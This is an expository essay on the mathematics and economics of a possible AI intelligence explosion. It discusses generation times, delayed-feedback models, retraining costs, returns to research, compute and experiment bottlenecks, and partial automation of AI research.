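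From then on chip speed doubles four times a year, or increases 16-fold annually. The explosion has become ordinary exponential growth at eight times the original pace. For the first three years and nine months, however, the two columns are identical, so an observer could not tell from chip speeds alone which process was heading for infinity.

### Four phases of an explosion

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely in practice. He expects the shortest feedback loops, such as an agent rewriting its own harness, to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the system changes. AI might greatly shorten the longer loops and still be limited by some step that takes a minimum amount of time.

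If so, an explosion could go through four phases. In the first, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. In the second, AI takes over more and more of the work and the generation time falls. Each round still improves capability by about the same percentage, but the rounds come faster and faster, so growth is super-exponential. In the third, the generation time has reached its minimum, and growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate set by the machines. In the fourth, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

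Only the second phase would fit the equations for singular growth, and only while the rounds kept getting shorter. The order of events also depends on Ord's assumption that each round multiplies capability by a roughly constant factor. If later rounds brought larger percentage gains, growth would stay super-exponential even after the rounds stopped getting shorter. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth would eventually become linear.

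In its last phase, an intelligence explosion could level off far below the near-perfect reasoning sometimes assumed in discussions of superintelligence. Ord lists several limits that could stop it, such as those of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. The system that started it might also have a flaw that none of its successors manages to fix. Two explosions could therefore end at quite different levels.

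### A model with delayed feedback

Separate rounds of improvement are a simplification, since companies work on several models at once. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences models progress as continuous and delays only the feedback. He assumes that the speed of research depends on the AI that existed half a year earlier, because an improvement has to go through training, testing and deployment before it helps anyone do research.

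Burtsev's capability scale is logarithmic. He takes a fixed set of tasks and averages the logarithms of the reductions in what it costs AI to do each one to a given standard. Equal steps up the scale therefore correspond to equal percentage savings, and a straight line on it would be exponential growth on a non-logarithmic scale.

A small step up this scale makes later research more productive through better AI, to the extent that the AI's contributions pass evaluation and reach the next system. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which lowers productivity. Dividing the first effect by the second gives what Burtsev calls the reproduction number, R, by analogy with epidemics. (This is not the growth exponent r.) For example, if a small advance makes later research 3% more productive through better AI and 2% less productive through harder problems, R is 1.5. Each gain leads to a larger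 one when R is above 1, but its effects die away when R is below 1.

It might seem that a company could make this amplification as fast as it liked by putting in more chips or more researchers. In Burtsev's model it can't. Imagine that a company gains a small lead over the path it would otherwise have followed, and that R is 1.5. More effort lets it exploit that lead sooner, but once it has done so, it must wait until the resulting improvements come back in the form of a better system. The lead can then grow by a factor of at most 1.5 during each delay. With a delay of half a year, that makes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times a year, no matter how much effort the company puts in. Written as a continuous growth rate, the ceiling is

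ln(R) / delay

where ln is the natural logarithm. More effort brings amplification closer to this ceiling. Raising the ceiling takes a higher R or a shorter delay.

Adding researchers may stop helping even before the delay becomes the constraint, because they can't speed up work that has to be done in sequence. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out that better tools for dividing up work can let more researchers work usefully at once. If those tools improve fast enough, automated research still leads to an explosion. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

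The ceiling in Burtsev's model limits how quickly a small lead multiplies, but capability itself can rise much faster than that might suggest. Burtsev shows this on a scale from 0, today's capability, to 1, the most that current methods can achieve. He places artificial general intelligence, meaning broad competence across many tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without any feedback from AI, capability reaches the first threshold after 24 years, a figure he chose to match expert surveys. He then varies only the strength of the feedback. The second column of this table, which follows from his equations, gives the factor by which AI at the first threshold would multiply research productivity, compared with today's AI, once researchers were using it.

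| Scenario | Boost from AI at first threshold | Years to first threshold | Years to second threshold | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | none | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 1.2 times | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3.6 times | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 13 times | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 650 times | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

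These numbers are illustrations, and Burtsev states that nobody has measured how strong the feedback is or how quickly research gets harder. The last row assumes a very large boost. The gap between the thresholds is also hard to interpret in practice, because distance on a logarithmic scale represents a multiple and Burtsev doesn't specify how large that multiple is.

Even so, the table shows that AI's help brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years in the smooth scaling scenario, although R never reaches 1 and progress therefore never amplifies itself. In the last row, the gap between the thresholds, 0.45 years, is shorter than the half-year delay, so the AI that crossed the first threshold hasn't yet affected research when the model reaches the second. Somewhat weaker AI from the preceding months has already made research productive enough to cover the remaining distance without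 the stronger system's help.

So a delay limits how often gains can compound, but it doesn't limit the size of a single step. In the example with yearly rounds, one round went from 1,806 to more than three million. Even if a better model takes six months to start speeding up research, people can't count on having six months between one major threshold and the next.

The amplification in Burtsev's model is temporary. As capability approaches the limit of current methods, research gets harder without bound, R falls towards zero, and progress slows. A new architecture or theory could raise the limit and start another burst.

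He also considers several organisations that learn from each other. The group can amplify its own progress even if no member has an R above 1, because an advance at one can speed up work at another, which can then speed up work at the first. In one comparison, three secretive laboratories with a delay of 0.3 years took 6.1 years to get from the first threshold to the second. Three that shared their advances took 2.8 years, despite a longer delay of 0.5 years and 20% less research effort. As in the table, these results depend largely on the chosen values, but they show that the organisation with the shortest rounds need not be part of the fastest explosion.

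### Fast growth without a singularity

An intelligence explosion could be dangerous even if a singularity is ruled out. Ord ends his paper by pointing out that a plain speed-up could be enough, without any change in the shape of the growth curve. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Safety researchers, company boards and governments would have a tenth of the time to deal with each advance, unless AI sped up their work too. Growth in the example with the three-month minimum ends up eight times as fast as at the start, which is close to this tenfold speed-up.

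Ord warns that short-run data can't settle whether growth is singular. Suppose capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Someone who knew only the equation dA/dt = kA^r would conclude that r was above 1 and a singularity was coming. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would increase about 310-fold in the first year and never become infinite. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the process. Fast growth later can make up for slow growth now, and rounds that are currently shrinking may stop doing so.

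This also limits what we can learn from the test Cunningham and colleagues proposed, which asks whether a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. Ord accepts that a result above 1% would be evidence for an explosion, but the result would apply only to the range of capability over which it was measured. As Liu and colleagues note, a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next.

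Self-amplifying progress may also be hard to recognise when it begins. In Burtsev's model, the rate of amplification rises smoothly from zero as R passes 1, so at first it looks like ordinary progress. A company could also advance quickly with R below 1 by spending more. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would have to see to tell steady growth from accelerating growth. If every improvement raises capability by 10% and the growth exponent is 1.39, their formula gives about 29 improvements for a 5% chance of error either way. By then capability would have risen about 16-fold. Their observer knows the starting rate and sees each improvement when it arrives, whereas real observers must rely on papers, benchmark scores and model releases. In the same model, uncertainty about when the explosion will happen shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining.

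Whether growth counts as super-exponential can also depend on the scale used to measure it. The Elo ratings used for chess programs are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Ord shows that singular growth, which reaches infinity by a finite date, is less sensitive to scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, its logarithm does too. But this holds only between measures that rise without limit together. For example, the average time an AI system works before making a mistake would become infinite if the system stopped making mistakes, even if its accuracy had only risen from 99.9% to 100% on one set of tasks. Ord thinks that METR's time horizon, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, has a similar weakness. It could go to infinity while a model still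 lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

Generation time is the easiest quantity in Ord's theorem for a company to record, since the company knows when each training run started and finished. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the initial training of large models and the reinforcement learning that follows.

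## How long does one round of AI development take, and how far can it shrink?

The length of a round depends on which part of the AI system changes. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, a company needs months to train a new large model, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. Each of the quick changes improves only a small part of the system, which limits how much it can contribute to an explosion.

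### Five kinds of improvement

The quickest round is a change to the harness, the software around a model. Ord thinks such a round can take as little as a few seconds. Testing whether the new version is better can take much longer, because the agent has to try it on real tasks, some of which take hours.

Further training of an existing model probably takes weeks or months. Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis report that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that its gains for 18 months came from further training alone. That is about one series every six months. The training itself may have taken much less time, because those six months also included research, testing and release.

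A new base model needs a large training run. For a leading model, this took about three months, according to Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Releases were one to two years apart.

A new chip design probably takes a year or more to become useful for training AI, because a factory has to make the chips and developers have to install large numbers of them. A new chip-making process takes even longer. Ord expects it to take decades, for example, to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips.

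| What changes | Rough time for one round | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Seconds to days | Everything the model has learned |
| Further training | Weeks to months | The base model |
| New large training run | About three months, plus preparation | The chips |
| New chip design | Probably a year or more | The chip-making process |
| New chip-making process | Up to decades | The laws of physics |

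### Which of these times do companies disclose?

Almost all of these figures are outside estimates. OpenAI's account of its own research gives the length of its July pause in reinforcement learning, but not the length of any training run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power, but gives no durations.

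OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently published a rough measure of how fast their models are improving. It is their record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives OpenAI's record, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 until then. Shorter training runs could have contributed to that, but so could larger runs or better methods. OpenAI had also spent much of the earlier period building on one base model, so part of the acceleration may come from returning to work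 it had neglected.

Release dates don't show exactly how long a round takes either, because weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch's figures on training time come from 38 large language models for which it has estimates. Ord's range of seconds to decades is an order-of-magnitude judgement, and the figure of a year or more for a chip design is a rough guess.

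### Why the quickest loops may run out first

A better harness helps a model use the abilities it already has. For example, an agent that keeps losing track of a long task may do much better once it has a file for notes. But rewriting the notes file a second time will help less than the first, and no number of rewrites will teach the model a subject it doesn't understand. This is why Ord expects the quick loops to stop producing gains.

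An experiment with a small language model suggests how quickly gains can tail off. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tested agents based on 18 AI models on improving the small model's optimiser, the part of the training code that determines how the model's numbers are adjusted. The best agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in 8.7 days. Its score after 24 hours works out at about 41% of the gap, so the next 7.7 days added only about as much as the first day.

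A newer model can restart the quick loop. After a day's work on the same task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had closed about 8% of the gap and GPT-5.6 Sol about 19%. So the quick loops may depend on the slow ones to keep producing improvements. However, the agents in this experiment did not become better researchers as they worked, and they could improve only one part of the training process. An agent that could change the whole process might take longer to run out of ideas.

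Further training can improve a model much more than a new harness can. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A company can therefore make a large advance without training a new base model, though it is less clear how many times it can do this. Ord suspects that gains from reinforcement learning may level off in areas where a computer can't automatically judge the quality of an answer.

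New base models can use any improvement in training methods or data, and new chips give all the faster loops more computing power. Chips currently improve more slowly than methods do. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, while the computing power a dollar buys grows by only 35%.

### Does retraining stop a software intelligence explosion?

A software intelligence explosion would have to come from better algorithms alone, without more chips. One objection is that most algorithmic improvements are of little use until someone trains a new model with them. If every new model takes three months to train, that might limit how fast progress can get.

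Davidson answers that better algorithms can also shorten training. Suppose a discovery halves the computation needed to train a model of a given quality. The developer can then train a better model in the usual time, or an equally good one in half the time. Developers have mostly chosen better models, but during an explosion they could use some of the gains to train faster.

He then estimates how much retraining would slow this acceleration. Without retraining, he guesses that the efficiency of AI software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. For a full round to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which requires one more doubling of efficiency. The pace of progress therefore doubles after every six doublings, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, retraining lowers r from 1.2 to about 1.17, which is still above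 1, so progress still accelerates.

Retraining slows the explosion proportionally more if it would otherwise have been very fast. If software had to double only once for the pace to double, retraining would raise that to two doublings, and acceleration would take twice as long. If software had to double ten times, the extra doubling would make acceleration take only 10% longer.

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model, which showed a much larger slowdown. It starts on the day a company finishes training an AI that can do all of the company's AI research, with algorithms doubling in efficiency roughly every month. In one version, each discovery improves the AI immediately. In the other, half the computing power goes to research and half to continually retraining the AI. The table shows how many months pass before capability goes to infinity, which in this model only marks the end of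 the explosion.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 100 days | Retraining, first run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 1.2 times in Davidson's first calculation. Davidson attributes the difference to how long training runs are when AI takes over the research. His first calculation assumes that they have been getting shorter for years as progress sped up, so they are already brief by then. The spreadsheet assumes that automation arrives suddenly, while a run still takes 30 or 100 days. The version with retraining also has only half as much computing power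 for research, which accounts for some of the slowdown.

He concludes that retraining won't prevent an explosion but makes one in under ten months unlikely, unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or large gains come without retraining, such as from ways to run the same AI system more cheaply. His model of retraining leaves out such gains.

Davidson describes all this as a rough note. He assumes that developers can keep shortening training by splitting it across more chips, and says that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't. He also sets no minimum on training time, though any minimum would rule out a singularity. On the other hand, his first calculation assumes that research pauses during each training run, but in practice a company can keep looking for better algorithms while a model trains.

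### What faster thinking does to a 26-week round

Suppose a round takes 26 weeks, with 10 weeks of thinking (which includes writing code), 10 weeks of training and 6 weeks of testing. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy. If AI does the thinking 100 times as fast, that stage shrinks from 10 weeks to a tenth of a week, and the whole round takes

0.1 + 10 + 6 = 16.1 weeks

So thinking 100 times as fast makes the round only 1.6 times as fast, which is Amdahl's law at work. If the company then halves the training time, the round takes

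0.1 + 5 + 6 = 11.1 weeks

which is 2.3 times as fast as the original. Testing, which began as less than a quarter of the round, now accounts for more than half of it. To make the round ten times as fast, the company would have to fit training and testing together into two and a half weeks.

These calculations assume that the company uses its faster thinkers only to finish sooner, but it could also let them think for longer. If it gave them one week instead of a tenth of a week, the round would take 17 weeks, but they would do as much thinking as the original team would do in 100 weeks. Each round might then produce a much better model, even if rounds were hardly shorter. How much better depends on what the AI can work out without running more experiments.

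### What could shorten a round

Training with less computation is the most direct way to save time. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a base model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Magic, a start-up that works on automating AI research, trained it for around half a million dollars. On the same chips, a fiftyfold saving could in principle cut a 100-day training run to two days. Magic instead did a run ten times as large and got a better model. Davidson expects developers to face this choice between a faster run and a better model repeatedly. The saving is relative to open models, and the most advanced companies may already use methods as efficient as Magic's.

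Small test runs save time by showing which ideas are worth a large run. Magic trained a series of models, each with about ten times the computation of the last, and fitted a curve to the results to predict how a bigger one would perform. Kaplan says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Companies waste fewer large runs as such forecasts improve. But a company still has to do the final run, because it needs the trained model to do the next round of research.

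Companies can also overlap their rounds. If a model takes nine months from the first plans to internal use, and a company starts a new one every three months, it will get a new model every three months. From the outside, this might look like a three-month round. But the earliest model that a model ready in month 9 can help plan starts then, and won't be ready until month 18. The feedback still takes nine months, unless the new model can improve projects already under way. It often can, for instance by building better practice tasks for a model that has finished its large training run and is about to start reinforcement learning.

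A more radical possibility is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while it works. There would be no separate generations, because the model could use what it learned on Monday in Tuesday's research. Developers today normally finish training a model before they put it to work, and an agent's notes don't change the underlying model. On the podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra listed a failure to solve continual learning among the most likely technical reasons the world might not have superintelligence by 2036, though he thought that outcome unlikely.

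Even with continual learning, feedback would be delayed by the time an AI takes to learn enough to make a difference. The version of Davidson's spreadsheet with retraining in effect models this, since the AI keeps adding to its training instead of waiting for a successor. Capability still rises slowly at first, because two months of extra training is a modest addition to the 100 days the AI has already had. With his middle assumptions, the explosion takes 16 months instead of five.

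### What could lengthen a round

Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. At that rate, a 100-day run would grow to more than six months within two years. Developers accept this because a longer run gets more computation out of the same chips. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

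There is a point at which a longer run stops being worthwhile. A run that has to finish on a certain date must start earlier if it is to last longer, so it begins with older chips and older methods. In Epoch AI's simplest model, the best length in years is

L = 1/g

where g is the continuous growth rate of whatever the developer gains by waiting. With algorithms improving threefold and chips 1.35-fold each year, g is ln(3) + ln(1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects the trend to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029.

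The same formula suggests that an intelligence explosion would push training times back down. If algorithms became twice as efficient every month, as in Davidson's spreadsheet, the best length for a training run would be about six weeks. A company that began a nine-month run would be using badly outdated methods by the end. This supports Davidson's view that training would shorten as progress sped up, provided progress sped up gradually enough for companies to adjust.

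Reinforcement learning may have the opposite effect, because developers want agents that can handle longer tasks. A model can't be trained on an attempt until the agent has finished it and a grader has scored it. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a model needs 500 updates in sequence, each of which requires a new set of attempts. The waiting adds up to three and a half days if an attempt takes ten minutes, and to more than five months if it takes eight hours. More chips let the model make more attempts at once, but they don't make a single attempt finish sooner. Developers can reduce the wait by updating the model while some attempts are still running, but the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly outdated version.

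The wait could be especially long when the task is AI research. To score an agent's new training method, the grader may have to train a model with it. If the method helps only in large models, that training run might need to last weeks before the grader can tell whether to reward the agent.

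## Would experiments, computing power and harder problems hold automated research back?

Davidson guessed a growth exponent of 1.2 when estimating how much retraining would slow an intelligence explosion. The real exponent depends on whether AI researchers multiply faster than the remaining problems get harder, and on how much those researchers can achieve if the supply of chips for their experiments doesn't grow with them.

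### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, adapt it to AI. Leaving experiments aside for now, it is

dA/dt = θA^φ L^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, L is the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ = 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers, because some of them make the same discoveries or get in each other's way.

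The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, that percentage falls as the software gets better, because the easy ideas have already been found. Cunningham and colleagues note that φ is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which have needed more and more research to keep improving at a steady rate.

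Now suppose that AI does all the research. A company has K chips for running AI researchers, and at first each researcher needs c chips. If the software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers, so

L = AK/c

Putting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = θ(K/c)^λ × A^(φ + λ)

The number of chips is fixed, so everything before the last term is constant, and the growth exponent is r = φ + λ. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, meaning the gain from a larger workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems. For example, if λ = 0.7, the percentage growth rate falls over time when φ = 0.2 (r = 0.9) and rises when φ = 0.4 (r = 1.1).

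### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the two outcomes with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third 4.5, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the process would reach infinity after eight months. The dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

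To find out which side of the line real research is on, Eth and Davidson estimate how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. Call this number the returns to research. In the equation above it equals λ/(1 − φ), which is above 1 whenever the growth exponent is. (Eth and Davidson write it as r, but it is a different quantity.) If there is no duplicated effort, the growth exponent is

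r = 2 − 1/returns

| Field | Returns to research | Growth exponent r, with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 1.38 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 | 1.71 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 1.75 |

The first five estimates come from Epoch AI and are very uncertain. The range for image recognition, for example, is 0.8 to 2.4. The last estimate is a rough one by Eth and Davidson, who compared a typical algorithm's 28% yearly improvement with growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

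Eth and Davidson think these numbers may be too low for modern AI, because they leave out gains from further training and better harnesses, as well as new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. Each of these might double the returns. Their best guess for the returns is between 1 and 4, which puts the growth exponent between 1 and 1.75.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate of 1.89 for language models. It also cites a lower central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, used in Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's 2025 report *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

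How quick would that be? Eth and Davidson suppose that software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. On that assumption, returns of 1.2 would make each doubling about 11% shorter than the last, and the process would reach infinity after nine months. At the top of Davidson and Houlden's range it would take two and a half months. At the bottom, software would improve about eightfold in the first year and then slow down sharply. (A minimum generation time would prevent the singular growth in the first two cases, as Ord showed.)

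Software can still improve quickly in a fizzle. With returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson roughly compare this to the recent pace of AI progress, which a growing supply of chips also helped drive.

The size of an explosion depends on when the returns drop below 1, as they must if there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit is close to human level. By their estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing up, and the largest training runs in early 2025 used nearly 100 times as many. That suggests AI systems could learn far more efficiently than they do.

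### Did researchers or chips make the progress?

All these estimates attribute better software to researchers, but the supply of chips was also growing quickly, and researchers used many of them to test ideas. If some of the progress came from having more chips, the returns to adding researchers alone are lower than those in the table.

In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in AI capability in recent years, though Kaplan still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This algorithmic progress suggests that a software intelligence explosion would have many improvements to draw on, but it doesn't show that algorithms would have improved as fast without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training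 runs and the rest to experiments.

Some algorithmic gains may also depend on models getting bigger. One estimate puts progress in pretraining at 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Data may also matter as much as methods. Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering out bad text gives a one-time gain, but that AI could help produce a continuing supply of practice tasks.

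Eth and Davidson give several reasons to doubt that experiments would hold automated research back. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Huge numbers of automated researchers could check every experiment for bugs, choose the most promising ones and stop each as soon as the answer was clear. They could also concentrate on harnesses and prompts, which need less compute to test.

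The first of these replies is weaker than it looks. Suppose a company has enough research compute for ten full-size training runs, and then finds a way to train today's model with half the compute. It can now run 20 experiments on models as good as today's. But if it uses the saving to make its next model better, a full-size test of that model takes as much compute as before, and the company can still run only ten. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this problem in a footnote, noting that experiments on a model the size of GPT-3 might reveal little about a "GPT-12".

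### A thousand times the researchers, the same experiments

How much this matters depends on whether researchers and experiments can replace each other. Let E be the amount of experimentation a company can afford. The simplest way to combine it with labour is the Cobb-Douglas form

F = E^γ L^(1 − γ)

where F is the effective research effort and γ (gamma) is the weight on experiments. F then takes the place of L in the research equation.

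A more general form lets the ease of replacement vary:

F = [γE^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Economists call the two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1, because plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when σ is below 1, because the scarcer input sets a limit. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

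Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, and AI multiplies labour by a thousand while experiments stay the same.

| Elasticity σ | Effective research effort rises |
|---|---|
| 0 (neither can replace the other at all) | not at all |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 32 times |
| 2.58 | about 330 times |

A million times as much labour would only double the effort if σ = 0.5, but would raise it a thousandfold if σ = 1.

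The growth exponent r also depends on how easily researchers can replace experiments. If they can do so easily, r is still φ + λ. In the Cobb-Douglas case, r drops to φ + (1 − γ)λ because only part of the effort grows with the software. If researchers and experiments are complements, experiments eventually limit progress and r falls to φ.

With Davidson and Houlden's returns of 1.2 and no duplicated effort, these exponents are 1.17, 0.67 and 0.17, so only the first case produces an explosion. The Cobb-Douglas case would need returns above 2. The complements case would need a φ above 1, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI.

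These conditions describe long-run growth, so they can miss a large jump at the start. In the Cobb-Douglas case, research effort still rises 32-fold when the AI workforce arrives. If there were no duplicated effort, progress would at first be 32 times as fast, then slow down.

### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, which should have led companies to use far more computing per employee if the two are good substitutes, but hardly any more if each is of little use without the other. Whitfill and Wu therefore measure the percentage by which computing per employee rises when wages go up by 1% relative to the price of computing. That percentage is σ if companies choose the least expensive mix of staff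 and computing for their research.

The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. In the basic version, where E is the computing available for research, σ is 2.58, which would make researchers and computing strong substitutes.

In a second version, E is the number of experiments a company can afford to run at close to the size of the leading models. The estimated elasticity then falls to −0.10. Elasticities can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

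The two versions disagree because computing became cheaper while the price of a near-full-size experiment rose even faster than wages. Over the same period, staff's share of spending shrank. If the spending that replaced it is priced as computing, companies were shifting money to something that was getting cheaper, so they seem to have been using it to replace staff. If it is priced as experiments, they were shifting money to something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they needed it and staff couldn't do the job instead.

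Whitfill and Wu report that their checks gave similar results, but the basic version is less robust than that suggests. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers its σ to 1.49, and calculating computing prices differently lowers it to 0.89, below the dividing line. Whitfill and Wu also note that if raw computing were the right measure, allowing for the size of the leading models shouldn't have changed the answer.

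The second version is more stable but relies on a doubtful assumption. Companies rarely disclose how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that research always uses a third as much as training. That ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, and it is hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Fixing the ratio also means that the number of near-full-size experiments a company can run never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot.

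So neither estimate is strong evidence, and both come from a period with nothing close to a thousandfold increase in labour. A company could learn much more by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this, and also suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers or twice as many chips, which would be cheaper.

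### When AI can do only part of the research

The discussion so far has assumed that AI researchers can do everything a human researcher does. Tadepalli drops this assumption and divides research into many tasks. AI progress then increases capability, which is Tadepalli's term for the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work AI can do per chip on the tasks it has already learned.

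Earlier models usually combine the two into a single quantity. Tadepalli objects that, if this were right, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Even if AI can do 90% of the tasks in unlimited amounts, the remaining 10% limit the speed-up. The limit is ten times if every task is strictly necessary (Amdahl's law), and about 370 times with the partial substitution between tasks that Tadepalli assumes (σ = 0.61). Research effort can rise past the limit only if AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks.

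Suppose instead that AI can do nearly every task, but the company has only enough chips to do the work of 1,000 researchers, alongside its 1,000 human ones. Total research effort can then at most double. So an explosion needs progress in both the range of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI work the company can run, and in the long run the slower of the two limits the speed.

Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon and data on how long software and research tasks take people. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs a human. The returns to research are 3.45 for capability, well above the 1 that an explosion requires, and 1.07 for efficiency, which is barely enough. The efficiency figure compares how fast AI is getting cheaper to run or train, at a fixed level of performance, with how fast companies have been hiring.

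Both figures are very uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of cases, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. A more reliable finding is that efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of cases. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did. Measuring how quickly AI gets cheaper to run would therefore tell us more about whether an explosion would follow than measuring everything else in the model.

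However, the model omits experiments, so the 49% includes explosions that a shortage of chips for experiments might have stopped. It also always leaves some tasks to people, and treats an AI with better research judgement than any human only as a more efficient AI.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within the software. If AI can improve only one of the processes involved in training a model, growth speeds up only until the others take up nearly all the compute. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and least with designing new architectures.

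Coming up with research ideas may be among the last tasks left to humans. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty lay in telling good ideas from bad ones.

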